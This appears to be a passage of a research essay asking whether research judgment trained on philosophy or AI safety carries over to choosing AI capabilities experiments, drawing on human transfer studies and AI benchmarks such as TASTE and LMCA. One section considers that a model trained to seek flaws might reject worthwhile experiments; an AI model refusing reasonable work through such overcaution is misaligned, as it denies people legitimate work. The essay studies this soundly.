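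On one set-up, a small model with about 100 million parameters, records of earlier experiments improved scores much more than longer reasoning did. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.61 at its low setting for reasoning effort and 0.65 at its highest. Giving it records of earlier experiments on the same set-up raised its low-effort score to 0.89. Across 13 language models, the best score without records was 0.62 and the worst score with them was 0.64.

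This is good evidence that the prior is local, but it doesn't show that better reasoning would be useless, because thinking for longer is different from having learned to think better. Without records, the 13 models' scores ranged from −0.36 to 0.62, so the choice of model mattered a lot. The stronger models may have reasoned better or may simply have known more about training, and we can't tell which from these scores. The task also leaves out experiment design, where the general skills should help most.

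"Local" knowledge can also apply to more than one set-up. Wang and colleagues gave the model 244 records from four pretraining set-ups and asked it about a fifth. The average score rose from 0.63 to 0.73. When the model had to pick three experiments out of sixteen, the gain it lost by missing the best one fell by about half on average, although it rose slightly on one of the five set-ups. All five involved small language models of the same broad type. The results show that knowledge of one training recipe carries over to another, but training recipes have much more in common with each other than with ethics.

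One of their cases, a variant of Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training, shows how records of past experiments can mislead. A simple statistical method based on the most similar past experiments predicted that the variant would help on a set-up called Nanochat, because similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere. But Nanochat's standard recipe already used Muon, and the variant increased prediction error by 0.036 bits per byte. The language model, which was given no records, predicted an increase of 0.035. To do so, it probably had to both know about Muon and recognize that this case differed from the earlier ones.

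General reasoning can also help a researcher who lacks a prior to get one cheaply. *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (2026) describes an AI system that first checks whether past experience is enough to decide on a research direction. If it is, the system uses it to pursue, revise or reject the direction. If not, the system identifies what it needs to know and runs a small pilot to find out. A philosopher in charge of a training budget could do something similar. The pilots would cost money that an experienced researcher could save, but the philosopher wouldn't have to rely on a wild guess.

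Safety research shares more of its judgment with capabilities research than philosophy does. Someone who runs safety experiments on language models learns how noisy test scores are and how models respond to fine-tuning, and some of that knowledge also applies to capabilities work. So training on empirical safety problems could improve capabilities judgment by teaching both general habits and relevant facts, while training on philosophy could help almost only through the habits. If this is right, training on philosophy should help a model more with designing experiments and interpreting results than with guessing which training method will work best.

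### Conceptual thinking in normal science

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that it underrates how much normal science depends on conceptual work. The commenter had wanted to know how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. Someone who trusted only experiments might suspect an error and repeat both measurements, but would get the same results. After trying several other methods and mostly getting 10, they would probably conclude that biology is messy and that results depend on the method.

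The commenter had a better explanation. The experiments behind the lower figure measured how quickly the chemical cleared from the gap between cells, and the researchers assumed that it cleared by reabsorption. The commenter thought it mostly drifted away, so both measurements were accurate but the lower one mostly measured drift. Finding a hidden assumption like this is conceptual work, and repeating the experiments wouldn't have revealed it.

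In reply, Carlsmith agreed that normal science involves a lot of conceptual thinking, as do many number-go-up tasks. But his category concerns how people check a claim once they have it. If an AI suggested that the lower figure really measured drift, people could plausibly test the suggestion. He also agreed that there will be market pressure to make AI good at conceptual thinking, because normal science needs it.

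The commenter wasn't satisfied, and replied that people can usually check a flaw an AI points out in a paper but can't easily check its report that nothing is missing. Rewarding a model for insights that people can verify might therefore leave it missing many others. Carlsmith answered that it wasn't clear why this would be any worse than asking an AI for a new model architecture and testing whether it trains more efficiently. He was looking for ways in which alignment research is harder to automate than capabilities research, and this problem seemed to affect both.

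They disagreed about verification, but both think capabilities research needs conceptual thinking insofar as it resembles normal science. This supports the view that some research taste transfers.

The neurotransmitter example doesn't show that the skill is entirely general, though. The habit of asking what a measurement measures could come from philosophy, but the explanation also required knowing from neuroscience that these chemicals can drift out of the gap. Someone with the habit but no neuroscience might be suspicious of both figures without knowing which was wrong. In capabilities research, too, a result can be misleading for many reasons, and the researcher has to know which are likely enough to check.

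### Experiment and discernment

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, makes a more ambitious argument for a shared skill. He distinguishes judging ideas by new evidence from judging them by discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible, elegant and consistent with what one already knows. Natural selection works entirely by trial and error. At the other extreme, human mathematicians built modern mathematics without proof-checking software because they could tell which ideas made sense.

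Most research uses both experiments and discernment. Byrnes compares experiments to fuel, and discernment to the engine and steering wheel. Researchers need discernment to work out which evidence would be useful, how to collect it and what to conclude from it. In support, he cites the history of science and engineering, where some people made far more lasting progress than others with the same amount of measurement. He thinks human discernment works in any field and can improve with practice even where there is no ground truth.

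If Byrnes is right, a philosopher and a capabilities researcher use the same faculty, but training it in one field wouldn't necessarily improve it in another. He gives the example that people who spend a lot of time thinking about mathematics get better at telling which mathematical ideas are plausible and important. This fits equally well with a general ability that improves everywhere with practice and with a general ability to learn that produces a separate sense of plausibility for each field. In the second case, years of philosophy would make someone a better judge of philosophical ideas but barely change their judgment of training methods. Studies of people offer some evidence about which explanation is closer to the truth.

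Byrnes also considers the objection that fields without ground truth, such as moral philosophy, have made no appreciable progress in fifty years. He thinks this is much too strong but has some truth to it. The objection is serious for anyone hoping to train judgment on philosophy, because if even experts have trouble telling good philosophical judgment from bad, a model trained on their verdicts may also learn their prejudices.

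Capabilities research depends more on judgment when each experiment takes more compute. Byrnes thinks pure trial and error is enough only where people can run an extraordinary number of trials. In the records that Wang and colleagues collected, an experiment on the 100-million-parameter model took about 18 hours on a single high-end chip, on average. An experiment that used reinforcement learning to train a larger model to write code took about 407 hours, or 23 times as much. A laboratory can try hundreds of changes in small experiments and keep whatever works, but it can't do this with its largest training runs. If judgment from philosophy or safety does transfer, it should help most with decisions about large experiments. Those decisions also depend most on an accurate prior, which training in philosophy or safety can't supply.

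### Could habits of argument do harm?

Habits that suit argument could also make someone worse at fast empirical work, and the history of AI gives some reason to think so. Nate Soares (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, recalls that AI researchers once tried to develop a working theory of cognition. They didn't succeed, and modern AI engineering consists of building enormous neural networks and training them on enormous amounts of data. Someone who favours ideas with a satisfying explanation might have thought it very unlikely that simply making the networks bigger would work.

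A critic's standards can also be wrong for choosing experiments. A philosopher who thinks an argument has a one in ten chance of being sound will usually reject it, but in the worked example, an idea with a one in ten chance of working was well worth a small test. A model that has learned to look for the decisive objection may find one to almost every new training method. It will usually be right that the method won't work, but it will also reject experiments that a laboratory should run.

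Careful argument also takes time, and it often can't change the decision. When the test in the example costs 2, its value is 8 if the idea has a 10 percent chance and 10 if the idea has a 40 percent chance. Two researchers who spend a day arguing over which figure is right waste the day, since they should run the test either way. Patient argument is more useful in philosophy, where there is no quick test to run instead.

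Safety research may teach a different habit, that of testing things which are very likely to be fine. Carlsmith points out that a failed capabilities run wastes time and money but the laboratory can try again, while a critical flaw in the case for a system's safety may leave no second chance. In the earlier example, the idea has a 90 percent chance of working. If failure loses 20, the test that costs 2 only breaks even. If failure loses 2,000, the idea isn't worth adopting untested, and the test is worth 88. A researcher used to the second situation would waste a good deal of computing by insisting on the test everywhere.

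Harm could plausibly occur in these ways, but there is little direct evidence that any of them is common. Soares's history shows that one research programme failed, but not that people who like theories choose bad experiments. Some sceptical habits clearly help in fast empirical work. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, for example, the strongest experts refused to trust small gains from a single run.

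A good general reasoner would notice that the stakes had changed and adjust. A model that has learned to look for flaws without learning why is more likely to get this wrong. Fine-tuning a model on thousands of philosophical objections, with a reward for each flaw it finds, might teach it to weigh evidence carefully or only to reject ideas. A developer could check by asking the model, before and after training, to review proposals for small experiments on ideas that are unlikely to work but would be valuable if they did, and seeing whether it approves fewer after training.

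## Does research judgment carry across fields in people?

To test directly whether research judgment carries across fields, researchers could train one group in philosophy or safety research and another in something unrelated, then compare how well the two groups choose machine-learning experiments. Nobody appears to have done this, but psychologists have studied narrower versions of the question for more than a century. Their results depend a great deal on what people practise.

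### Practising a narrow task

Schools long taught Latin and mathematics partly because these subjects were thought to help pupils reason better about everything else. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested whether practice in one task improves performance on others. In one experiment, people guessed the areas of paper shapes and learned the true area after each guess. After one to two thousand guesses they were much better at it, but they had improved less on shapes they hadn't practised, and some hadn't improved on those at all.

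Skill was uneven even within the practised task. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 square centimetres, but only 3.1 for areas of 42. With only ten guesses at each size, any single difference could be due to chance, but in four of the six sets of results, Thorndike and Woodworth found too many large differences for chance to explain. They concluded that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share identical elements.

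One participant, an exception, noticed a tendency to guess too low and corrected for it, which helped with other shapes too. Thorndike and Woodworth counted the correction as a shared element. On this reading, their theory allows quite wide transfer, as long as people learn something that applies widely.

In 2017, the psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet pooled more recent experiments on far transfer, in which children learned chess or music, or practised holding information in mind while using it. On average, the children made small to moderate gains on tests of thinking and schoolwork, but the gains were smaller in the better-designed studies, especially those in which the comparison group also did something engaging. In 2019, Sala, Gobet and colleagues pooled earlier reviews of such training and found that far transfer was about zero after they allowed for placebo effects and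 for journals' preference for positive results.

This is a good reason to distrust any gain that lacks a proper comparison group, in models as well as in people. It is weaker evidence about training in philosophy or safety, because chess players mostly learn to recognise positions on a chessboard, which don't come up in training models. A safety researcher who learns to question what a test measures has learned something a capabilities researcher could use right away.

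### Teaching people how to weigh evidence

Some psychologists therefore tried teaching widely useful rules directly. In *Teaching reasoning*, Nisbett, Fong and colleagues (1987) argued that their field had been too pessimistic, and that even brief formal training can improve how people reason about everyday events. Their favourite example is the law of large numbers, which says that large samples are a better guide than small ones. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) had shown that people use this rule more after a lesson. The lessons took less than an hour, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Education and a Civil Society*.

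The Academy's example concerns Catherine, who often has an excellent first meal at a restaurant and is then disappointed when she goes back. Many restaurants serve an excellent meal some of the time, but few do so every time, so on average her second meal will be worse. When a laboratory tries a hundred changes and reruns the best one, the second result will often be worse for the same reason. Someone who really understands Catherine's problem ought to expect this.

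In these experiments, people who saw examples from one kind of topic improved just as much on quite different topics, a remarkably high transfer ratio of about 1. But they took the tests soon after the lesson. When Fong and Nisbett later tested students after a two-week delay, they found that students had kept more of the benefit on the topic they had trained on than on other topics, although some of the wider benefit remained. *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers, uses the law of large numbers to illustrate how people learn a general principle in one situation and then often fail to apply it in another.

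Longer training may last better. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett tested University of Michigan students at the start of graduate school and again two years later. One question presented a 35 percent rise in bald eagle sightings in a survey as proof that the eagle population was growing. Students did well if they saw that sightings of other birds mattered too, because if those had also risen, more people might have joined the survey. Looking for other explanations like this is one of the habits that philosophy, safety and capabilities research seem to share.

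Psychology students' average gain on such questions was about 1.1 times the standard deviation of individual gains, compared with about 0.33 for medical students. Law and chemistry students made no significant gain. All four groups improved slightly on verbal reasoning, so better test-taking alone doesn't explain the difference. Lehman and colleagues attribute it to what each field teaches. Psychologists and doctors work with noisy data and confounded causes, while chemists can usually rely on the same reaction giving the same result.

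The psychology and chemistry samples were small (24 and 18 students), and the effect on psychology students was smaller when the researchers repeated the study at another university. Students also chose their own fields. But each student served as their own baseline, and general maturity or practice at the test does not easily explain the pattern across fields.

The results on logic are less encouraging for anyone hoping to train judgment on philosophy. In a well-known puzzle, four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to check that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, and few people get it. Lehman and colleagues report that a whole course in logic didn't make people better at problems of this kind, but a brief lesson on what it means to be under an obligation did. About 60 percent of people solved a version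 phrased in terms of meeting a condition before taking an action, compared with 20 percent for the card version. Courses on informal fallacies didn't help with logical problems either, according to the summary of Nisbett's research in *Is Rationality Teachable?*.

People seem to transfer rules that match situations they can recognise, such as a small sample or a missing comparison group, much more than purely formal rules. A philosophy course that teaches students to look for hidden assumptions in real arguments may therefore improve their judgment more than one that teaches them to manipulate symbols.

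Designing experiments is closer to research taste than answering questions about them. In *Strategies of Knowledge Acquisition*, Deanna Kuhn and colleagues had community-college adults and preteens work on problems twice a week for ten weeks. Participants had to find out which of several factors affected an outcome, for example by changing one factor and holding the others fixed. Halfway through, the researchers switched them to new problems, for example from physical to social ones. Both groups kept using the better strategies they had developed. The participants were beginners learning a basic method, so experts who already use it might gain much less from practice in another field.

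### Does studying philosophy make people better thinkers?

Philosophy departments advertise their students' excellent scores on graduate and law school admission tests, but good reasoners may be more likely to choose philosophy. In *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, Prinzing and Vazquez (2024) found that students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course already scored far above the population average on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers. They concluded that there was, at the time, no strong evidence either way about the effect of studying philosophy.

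A year later, Prinzing and Vazquez (2025) had much better data. Their paper, *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, used surveys of 649,511 students at 804 American colleges, including 4,843 philosophy majors. The surveys recorded students' SAT scores from before college and, for those who graduated between 1994 and 2004, their scores on tests taken at the end of college. By comparing students with similar SAT scores, they removed much of the advantage that philosophy students started with.

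That starting advantage was real. A student one standard deviation above average on the verbal part of the SAT had 57 percent greater odds of majoring in philosophy. But philosophy students also did better than their SAT scores predicted:

| Outcome at the end of college | Philosophy majors compared with others, after adjusting for the starting score |
|---|---|
| Verbal reasoning (GRE) | 573 against 540 points, or 0.48 standard deviations higher |
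| Law school admission test (LSAT) | 157 against 155 points, or 0.35 higher |
| Quantitative reasoning (GRE) | No significant difference |
| Self-reported habits of mind, such as curiosity | 0.24 higher |
| Self-reported openness to other views | 0.21 higher |

Philosophy ranked first out of 57 majors on both the verbal test and the law test, and 30th on the quantitative test. Prinzing and Vazquez also checked whether only the strongest philosophy students take these tests, and found no sign that this was more common in philosophy than in other majors. A second method, which weights students by how likely they were to choose philosophy, produced almost the same result, an effect of about 30 points on the verbal test.

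None of this fully rules out self-selection, as the researchers acknowledge. The SAT has no section on logical reasoning, so two students with the same SAT score may have differed in logical ability before college. A student who chooses philosophy probably enjoys arguing, and might have become better at it in any major. Still, this is decent evidence that studying philosophy improves some kinds of thinking.

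However, the verbal and law tests are quite close to philosophy itself, since both depend on careful reading of arguments, which philosophy students practise every week. Philosophy gave no advantage on the quantitative test, which is closer to the skill needed to interpret a noisy training run. None of the tests required students to choose a problem or design an experiment.

Philosophical training doesn't protect professional philosophers from some simple errors. In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and other people pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. Two of the dilemmas were whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others and whether to divert the trolley so that it kills one person. The order affected philosophers' answers about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general moral principles the philosophers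 endorsed afterwards.

In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked some participants to pause and think about other ways of describing the case. Neither this nor expertise on the specific issue reduced the effect. This is discouraging even for near transfer, since these philosophers were working within their own field. It doesn't contradict Prinzing and Vazquez, because someone can get better at analysing arguments and still be swayed by which case they judge first. The AI models that Baig and colleagues tested also changed their preferences when the researchers swapped the order of two proposals, and a developer who trains a model on philosophers' verdicts can't count on those verdicts to correct this. Safety researchers' verdicts have a related problem, because the researchers often disagree.

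### Forecasters who are good at many topics

Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran tournaments in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of events in world politics. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, was led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It measured accuracy with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability given − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't

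Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80 percent about an event that happens gets 0.04, and someone who says 50 percent gets 0.25.

Tetlock, Mellers and their colleagues randomly assigned some volunteers to about an hour of forecasting training, which covered skills such as using base rates and averaging several estimates. Over four years, the trained forecasters' scores were 6 to 11 percent better than those of untrained ones. Because the assignment was random, we can be fairly confident that the training caused the improvement. The forecasting questions covered many subjects that the training hadn't, so the study shows transfer across topics. It doesn't show transfer from one kind of judgment to another, because the volunteers were both trained and tested in forecasting.

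Each year, the project also put its most accurate 2 percent, the "superforecasters", into teams. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers 2015) reports that they stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions and many topics, even though one would expect some to have been lucky. They included a pharmacist and a photographer, and none of them could have been an expert on every topic in the tournament. Some of their accuracy probably came from working together. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that teams had an average advantage of 23 percent over individuals.

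In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) gave superforecasters, ordinary forecasters and undergraduates two medical problems that come close to testing whether good forecasters also choose good experiments. In the first, a patient has an 80 percent chance of having disease A and otherwise has disease B, and the doctor will treat whichever looks more likely. One test is positive for 90 percent of patients with A and 20 percent of patients with B. The other is positive for 90 percent of patients with B and 10 percent of patients with A.

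The second test is slightly better. With no test, the doctor gives the right treatment 80 percent of the time. The first test raises this to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 88 percent, and the second to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 90 percent. Many people still prefer the first test, since it will probably confirm the disease they already suspect. Seventy-seven percent of superforecasters chose the second test, as did 63 percent of ordinary forecasters and 54 percent of undergraduates.

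The second problem offers a test that can't change the treatment. One disease has a probability of 80 percent, and two others share the remaining 20. A positive result would point to one of the less likely diseases and a negative result to the other, but the most likely disease gives either result equally often and remains the most likely in both cases. Seventy-one percent of superforecasters declined the test, as did 63 percent of ordinary forecasters and 38 percent of undergraduates.

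These differences are impressive for people selected on something else. But Mellers and colleagues didn't train anyone, so the results show that the skills are correlated, but not that practice at one improves another. The superforecasters were also older and better educated than the undergraduates, and perhaps more motivated. Across individuals, the correlations between different measures of judgment averaged only 0.20. Some of that weakness must come from measuring a skill with only one or two questions, but many people could still be good at one kind of judgment and mediocre at another.

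It is also unclear how well generalists do against people who know a field. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* calls it a common misconception that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30 percent. That figure comes from the project's best method of combining many forecasts, so it doesn't show that the individual forecasters were 30 percent better. The review found few studies that compare generalists with experts, and in the best one the forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. That would be a good result for a generalist, but capabilities researchers may be harder to match because they get much faster feedback on their guesses than most professionals do.

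### What happens to scientists who change fields

Scientists who move to a new topic keep their judgment, but much of their knowledge no longer applies. In *The pivot penalty in research*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Hill and colleagues compared the journals cited in each of millions of papers with those its author had cited before, and treated a large difference as a large pivot. About 7 percent of the papers closest to their author's earlier work were among the most-cited 5 percent in their field and year, compared with about 2 percent of the papers with the largest pivots. The researchers found a similar penalty in patents and in nearly every field of science, and it has grown over the past five decades.

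If research taste were highly general and accounted for most of a researcher's success, the pivot penalty should be small. But citations depend on more than taste. A newcomer may choose an excellent problem but miss a paper that every insider knows, or write a good paper that insiders overlook because they have never heard of the author. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a referee's report, also mentions the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer as possible explanations for the penalty. The referee thought the research under-explored the benefits of pivoting.

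Students who change fields before starting a doctorate have little reputation to lose, so they make a useful comparison. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) examined 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at one large university, about 38.5 percent of them from people who wanted to change subject. The average applicant changing subject was 5.3 percent less likely to be admitted than applicants with similar grades and backgrounds, a drop of 0.8 percentage points from a base of 15 percent. Those who enrolled also took longer to graduate, and their rate of graduating at any given time was 10.7 percent lower.

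Once enrolled, however, they published as much as other students, and Xiang and colleagues found no significant difference in citations. This suggests that losing contacts and reputation explains part of the penalty for established scientists, and that newcomers can make up for missing knowledge in a few years. It could also mean that admissions committees accepted only the most promising outsiders. The students who changed subject were no more likely than others to produce exceptional work, so there is no sign here that an outsider's judgment is an advantage in itself.

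Neither study separates choosing a problem from carrying out the work. To isolate taste, researchers could give scientists from neighbouring fields the same briefing on a field, then ask them to rank proposed experiments in it whose results are known but unpublished. If scientists with good records in their own fields did much better than those with poor records, that would be evidence of general taste.

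### Safety ideas that improved capabilities

Safety research has made AI models more useful in several cases. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide to work that serves both aims, calls reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the most prominent case. In RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model gets higher rewards for answers that the second rates highly.

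Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them concerned mainly with safety, developed the modern version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017. They wanted to train systems on goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. RLHF then became standard in commercial chatbots.

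Safety researchers still argue about whether this did more harm than good. Defenders of the early work think companies would soon have found some way to make models follow instructions, and that safety researchers needed a basic method before they could study its failures. Critics think the method was important in turning a text predictor into ChatGPT, whose success drew money and competitors into the field sooner. They disagree about timing, and neither side needs to claim that working on safety gave anyone better taste in capabilities experiments.

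RLHF didn't come only from safety research. Researchers whose main purpose wasn't safety had been training computer agents with human feedback since at least 2008. The researchers who developed RLHF in 2017 were already skilled in machine learning. They could have learned through their technical work how to choose experiments, then applied that skill to a problem they cared about.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, provides a clearer case of one finding shaping a new design. Anthropic researchers found that language models contain "induction heads". When a word appears for the second time, these parts of the model find what followed it the first time and predict that it will follow again. A group mostly at Stanford, led by Daniel Fu and Tri Dao, then based a small test on this behaviour for state-space models, an alternative to the transformer, the standard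 design for language models.

Existing state-space models did badly on the test, so the group designed a new layer, called H3, that could pass it. On ordinary web text, the resulting model came within 0.4 points of a transformer's perplexity, a measure of prediction error. A hybrid that kept two of the transformer's attention layers beat the transformer by 1.0 point. So interpretability influenced the design of a new architecture, as some safety researchers had feared. But it was capabilities researchers who saw that induction heads would make a good test. They used their own taste to pick a useful fact out of interpretability research, and the fact would have been just as useful if Anthropic's researchers had found it by accident.

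A good idea can help anyone who reads about it, whether or not they have research taste. If taste had transferred, the same researchers would make better choices across many decisions, including ones unrelated to their earlier discoveries. A single success can't show this. We also hear about the safety ideas that turned out to be useful and not about those that had no effect on capabilities, so we can't tell how often safety ideas help capabilities work.

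It is equally hard to tell why some people do well in both fields. Dario Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 and later helped lead the development of GPT-3, but he had already led work on a speech recognition system before the paper came out. His later success is not clear evidence that safety research sharpened his judgment, because someone with his ability might have chosen good experiments in any field. Separating talent from training would require comparing researchers who moved from safety to capabilities with equally able ones who had never worked on safety, and counting their failed experiments as well as their famous ones. Large AI companies could probably do this with their internal records.

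In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the prompt "let's think step by step" to questions for one of OpenAI's models, and its accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems rose from 17.7 to 78.7 percent. The prompt also helped on other kinds of reasoning problems. Critics of training conceptual reasoning cite this prompt, but the researchers were trying to improve models' reasoning and didn't need safety judgment to do so. Writing out intermediate steps helps with many problems because one doesn't have to hold everything in mind at once. The result shows that a general technique can have general benefits, but it isn't evidence that a person or model trained to judge safety proposals becomes better at judging anything else.

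### How far this applies to AI models

People lose a lot of knowledge when they change fields, but a large language model loses much less. It has already read about statistics, ethics and training neural networks, so a model fine-tuned on philosophy isn't a newcomer to machine learning as a philosopher would be. The pivot penalty therefore probably overstates how much worse the model's judgment would be in a new field. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that models still lack knowledge of particular set-ups, but a developer can put records of past experiments in the prompt, which is much quicker than sending a philosopher to work in a laboratory for two years.

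Scientists may be getting a similar advantage from language models. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) found that the average distance senior researchers moved from their earlier topics rose from 0.223 in 2022 to 0.256 in 2025, while the distance for junior researchers hardly changed. Experienced scientists might be using the models to fill in what they don't know about a new field, while relying on judgment they developed in the old one. The rise could equally come from scientists in every field taking up AI as a topic, and these figures don't measure the quality of the work in the new fields.

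Training might also help a model less because of what it already knows. Fong and colleagues were partly teaching people a rule, the law of large numbers, that many of them couldn't have stated. Any current model can state it and give examples from five fields. Its weakness is more like that of people who fail the card puzzle but solve the same puzzle about permissions, because they can use the rule but don't recognise that it applies. Claude Fable 5.1's failure to repeat noisy training runs looks like this kind of problem.

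Training a model on safety or philosophy could affect its judgment in capabilities work in two very different ways. The model might learn to check whether the evidence is strong enough in any setting, and the benefit could then be as broad as in Fong and colleagues' short lessons. Or it might learn to check only when the prompt looks like a safety proposal, much as people in a 1901 study learned to judge areas of 42 square centimetres but remained poor at judging 41. Human studies make both outcomes plausible but can't show which is more likely, because updating a model's weights over thousands of examples may have little in common with how a student learns from a lecture.

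Thorndike and Woodworth tested only whether practice at one task made people better at another, but they noted that it might instead help people improve faster once they started practising the second. Later studies of transfer have often left out this possibility. A model trained on safety judgment could at first be no better at choosing capabilities experiments, yet need only half as many examples to learn to choose them well. A test given straight after the safety training would miss this benefit, but a company that planned to train the model on capabilities experiments anyway would get it.

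Models are at least much easier to experiment on than people. Prinzing and Vazquez had to adjust for students' choices because nobody can randomly assign half a million teenagers to study philosophy. A developer can choose which copy of a model to train on philosophy.

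## Are the AI models that judge arguments and safety proposals best also best at choosing capabilities experiments?

If judgment is much the same skill in every field, the models that judge philosophical arguments and safety proposals well should also choose good capabilities experiments. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough comparison. Seven models have taken both the main test of safety judgment and the main test of experiment choice, and their rankings on the two are almost unrelated. But the safety test is so noisy that this result is very weak evidence, and a small change to the test's instructions makes the rankings look fairly similar.

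### Judging safety proposals

The safety test is TASTE, which Baig and colleagues published in August 2026. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions. One question came from an imaginary researcher whose defences against malicious instructions did well on tests but failed in real use. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They first worked alone, then met in pairs to discuss disagreements and revise their scores.

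When a researcher preferred one of two answers to the same question in the first round of scoring, researchers from the other pair agreed only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49 percent across all the revised scores. It reached 68 percent only for revised scores in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues kept only these scores, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least 2 points. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166. In most of the 92 remaining pairs, the two proposals were written for different questions.

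Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with 77 percent of these labels. Dropping a different selection of the over-used pairs could have produced an estimate anywhere from 70 to 82 percent. One researcher supplied about 40 percent of the labels. The filtering also removed the close calls, which may be where taste matters most. Nobody ran the proposed experiments, so the labels show what confident researchers thought of the proposals, not whether the research would have worked.

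The transcripts of the discussions suggest that the labels reflect both technical forecasts and personal priorities. In 23 percent of the disagreements, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. In another 21 percent, they weighed importance, novelty and ease differently, and in 17 percent, one of them had misread the proposal. A model trained on such labels would learn a mixture of forecasts and priorities, and capabilities research could make more use of the forecasts.

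The best of the 19 models was Claude Fable 5, at 60 percent. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 41 percent, and the average was 52. To see how much luck could explain, suppose a model guesses on every pair:

standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 92) ≈ 0.052, or 5.2 percentage points

Fable 5 got about 55 pairs right, 1.9 standard errors above the 46 expected from guessing. A single guesser has about a 4 percent chance of doing at least that well, but if 19 models guessed independently, there would be about an even chance that at least one of them did. The standard deviation of the models' scores is 5.1 points, almost exactly what guessing would produce. The models could still differ in ability, because they all judged the same pairs, and shared mistakes would pull their scores together. The true margin of error is also wider than calculated, since many pairs share a proposal. Baig and colleagues warn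 against drawing conclusions about which models are better.

There is somewhat better evidence that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48 percent at its lowest reasoning effort to 60 percent at its highest. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, it reached 69 percent, more than three standard errors above chance. This implies it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right, which is worse than guessing.

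The likely reason is that the models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. That is only about three pairs, but it fits the models' written explanations. So a model can score badly on TASTE because of a bias that has little to do with its assessment of the research, and a better prompt might fix that bias.

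### Judging arguments

Philosophical questions have no answer key, so *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) tests conceptual reasoning by scoring the quality of individual arguments. Its Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset (LMCA) contains short texts that defend a position, critiques of each text, and expert ratings of the critiques. The 2026 version has 1,461 critiques of 560 texts, on subjects including decision theory, ethics and AI risk.

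One of the texts contains an argument that is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the premise about Bertie and Madeline already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique's strength at or near 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, because that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. They gave between 0.95 and 1 to a second critique, which points out that the moral claim enters with the other premise, because calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs as well. Claude Opus 4 rated the first critique at 0.9.

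The experts rate each critique on its strength, correctness and clarity, and on how central its target is to the text. They also note irrelevant material and whether the critique sticks to a single issue, then give an overall rating. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports each model's score, which is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Because the experts don't fully agree with each other, even an excellent judge would probably score only about 85.

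As in TASTE, the labels depend heavily on one person, Emery Cooper, who rated nearly every critique, although four to six people independently rated about 50 of them and discussed those for seven or eight hours. A model that shared Cooper's philosophical leanings might therefore score slightly higher than an equally good model that didn't.

LMCA makes up 60 percent of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues introduced in August 2026. Another 20 percent is a consistency test. For example, a model that gives a claim a 30 percent probability shouldn't give a 40 percent probability to that claim and a second claim both being true. The last 20 percent is multiple-choice questions in decision theory, about situations where someone can predict the model's actions or where the model interacts with copies of itself. The other two tests have ceilings of about 100, so the ceiling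 for the whole index is about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. The index can therefore separate models much better than TASTE can. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash each led their company's models on many outside tests, but none was its company's best on the index. Fable 5 got 98 percent of the decision theory questions right, so most of the gap between it and Opus 5 must have come from judging arguments or from consistency.

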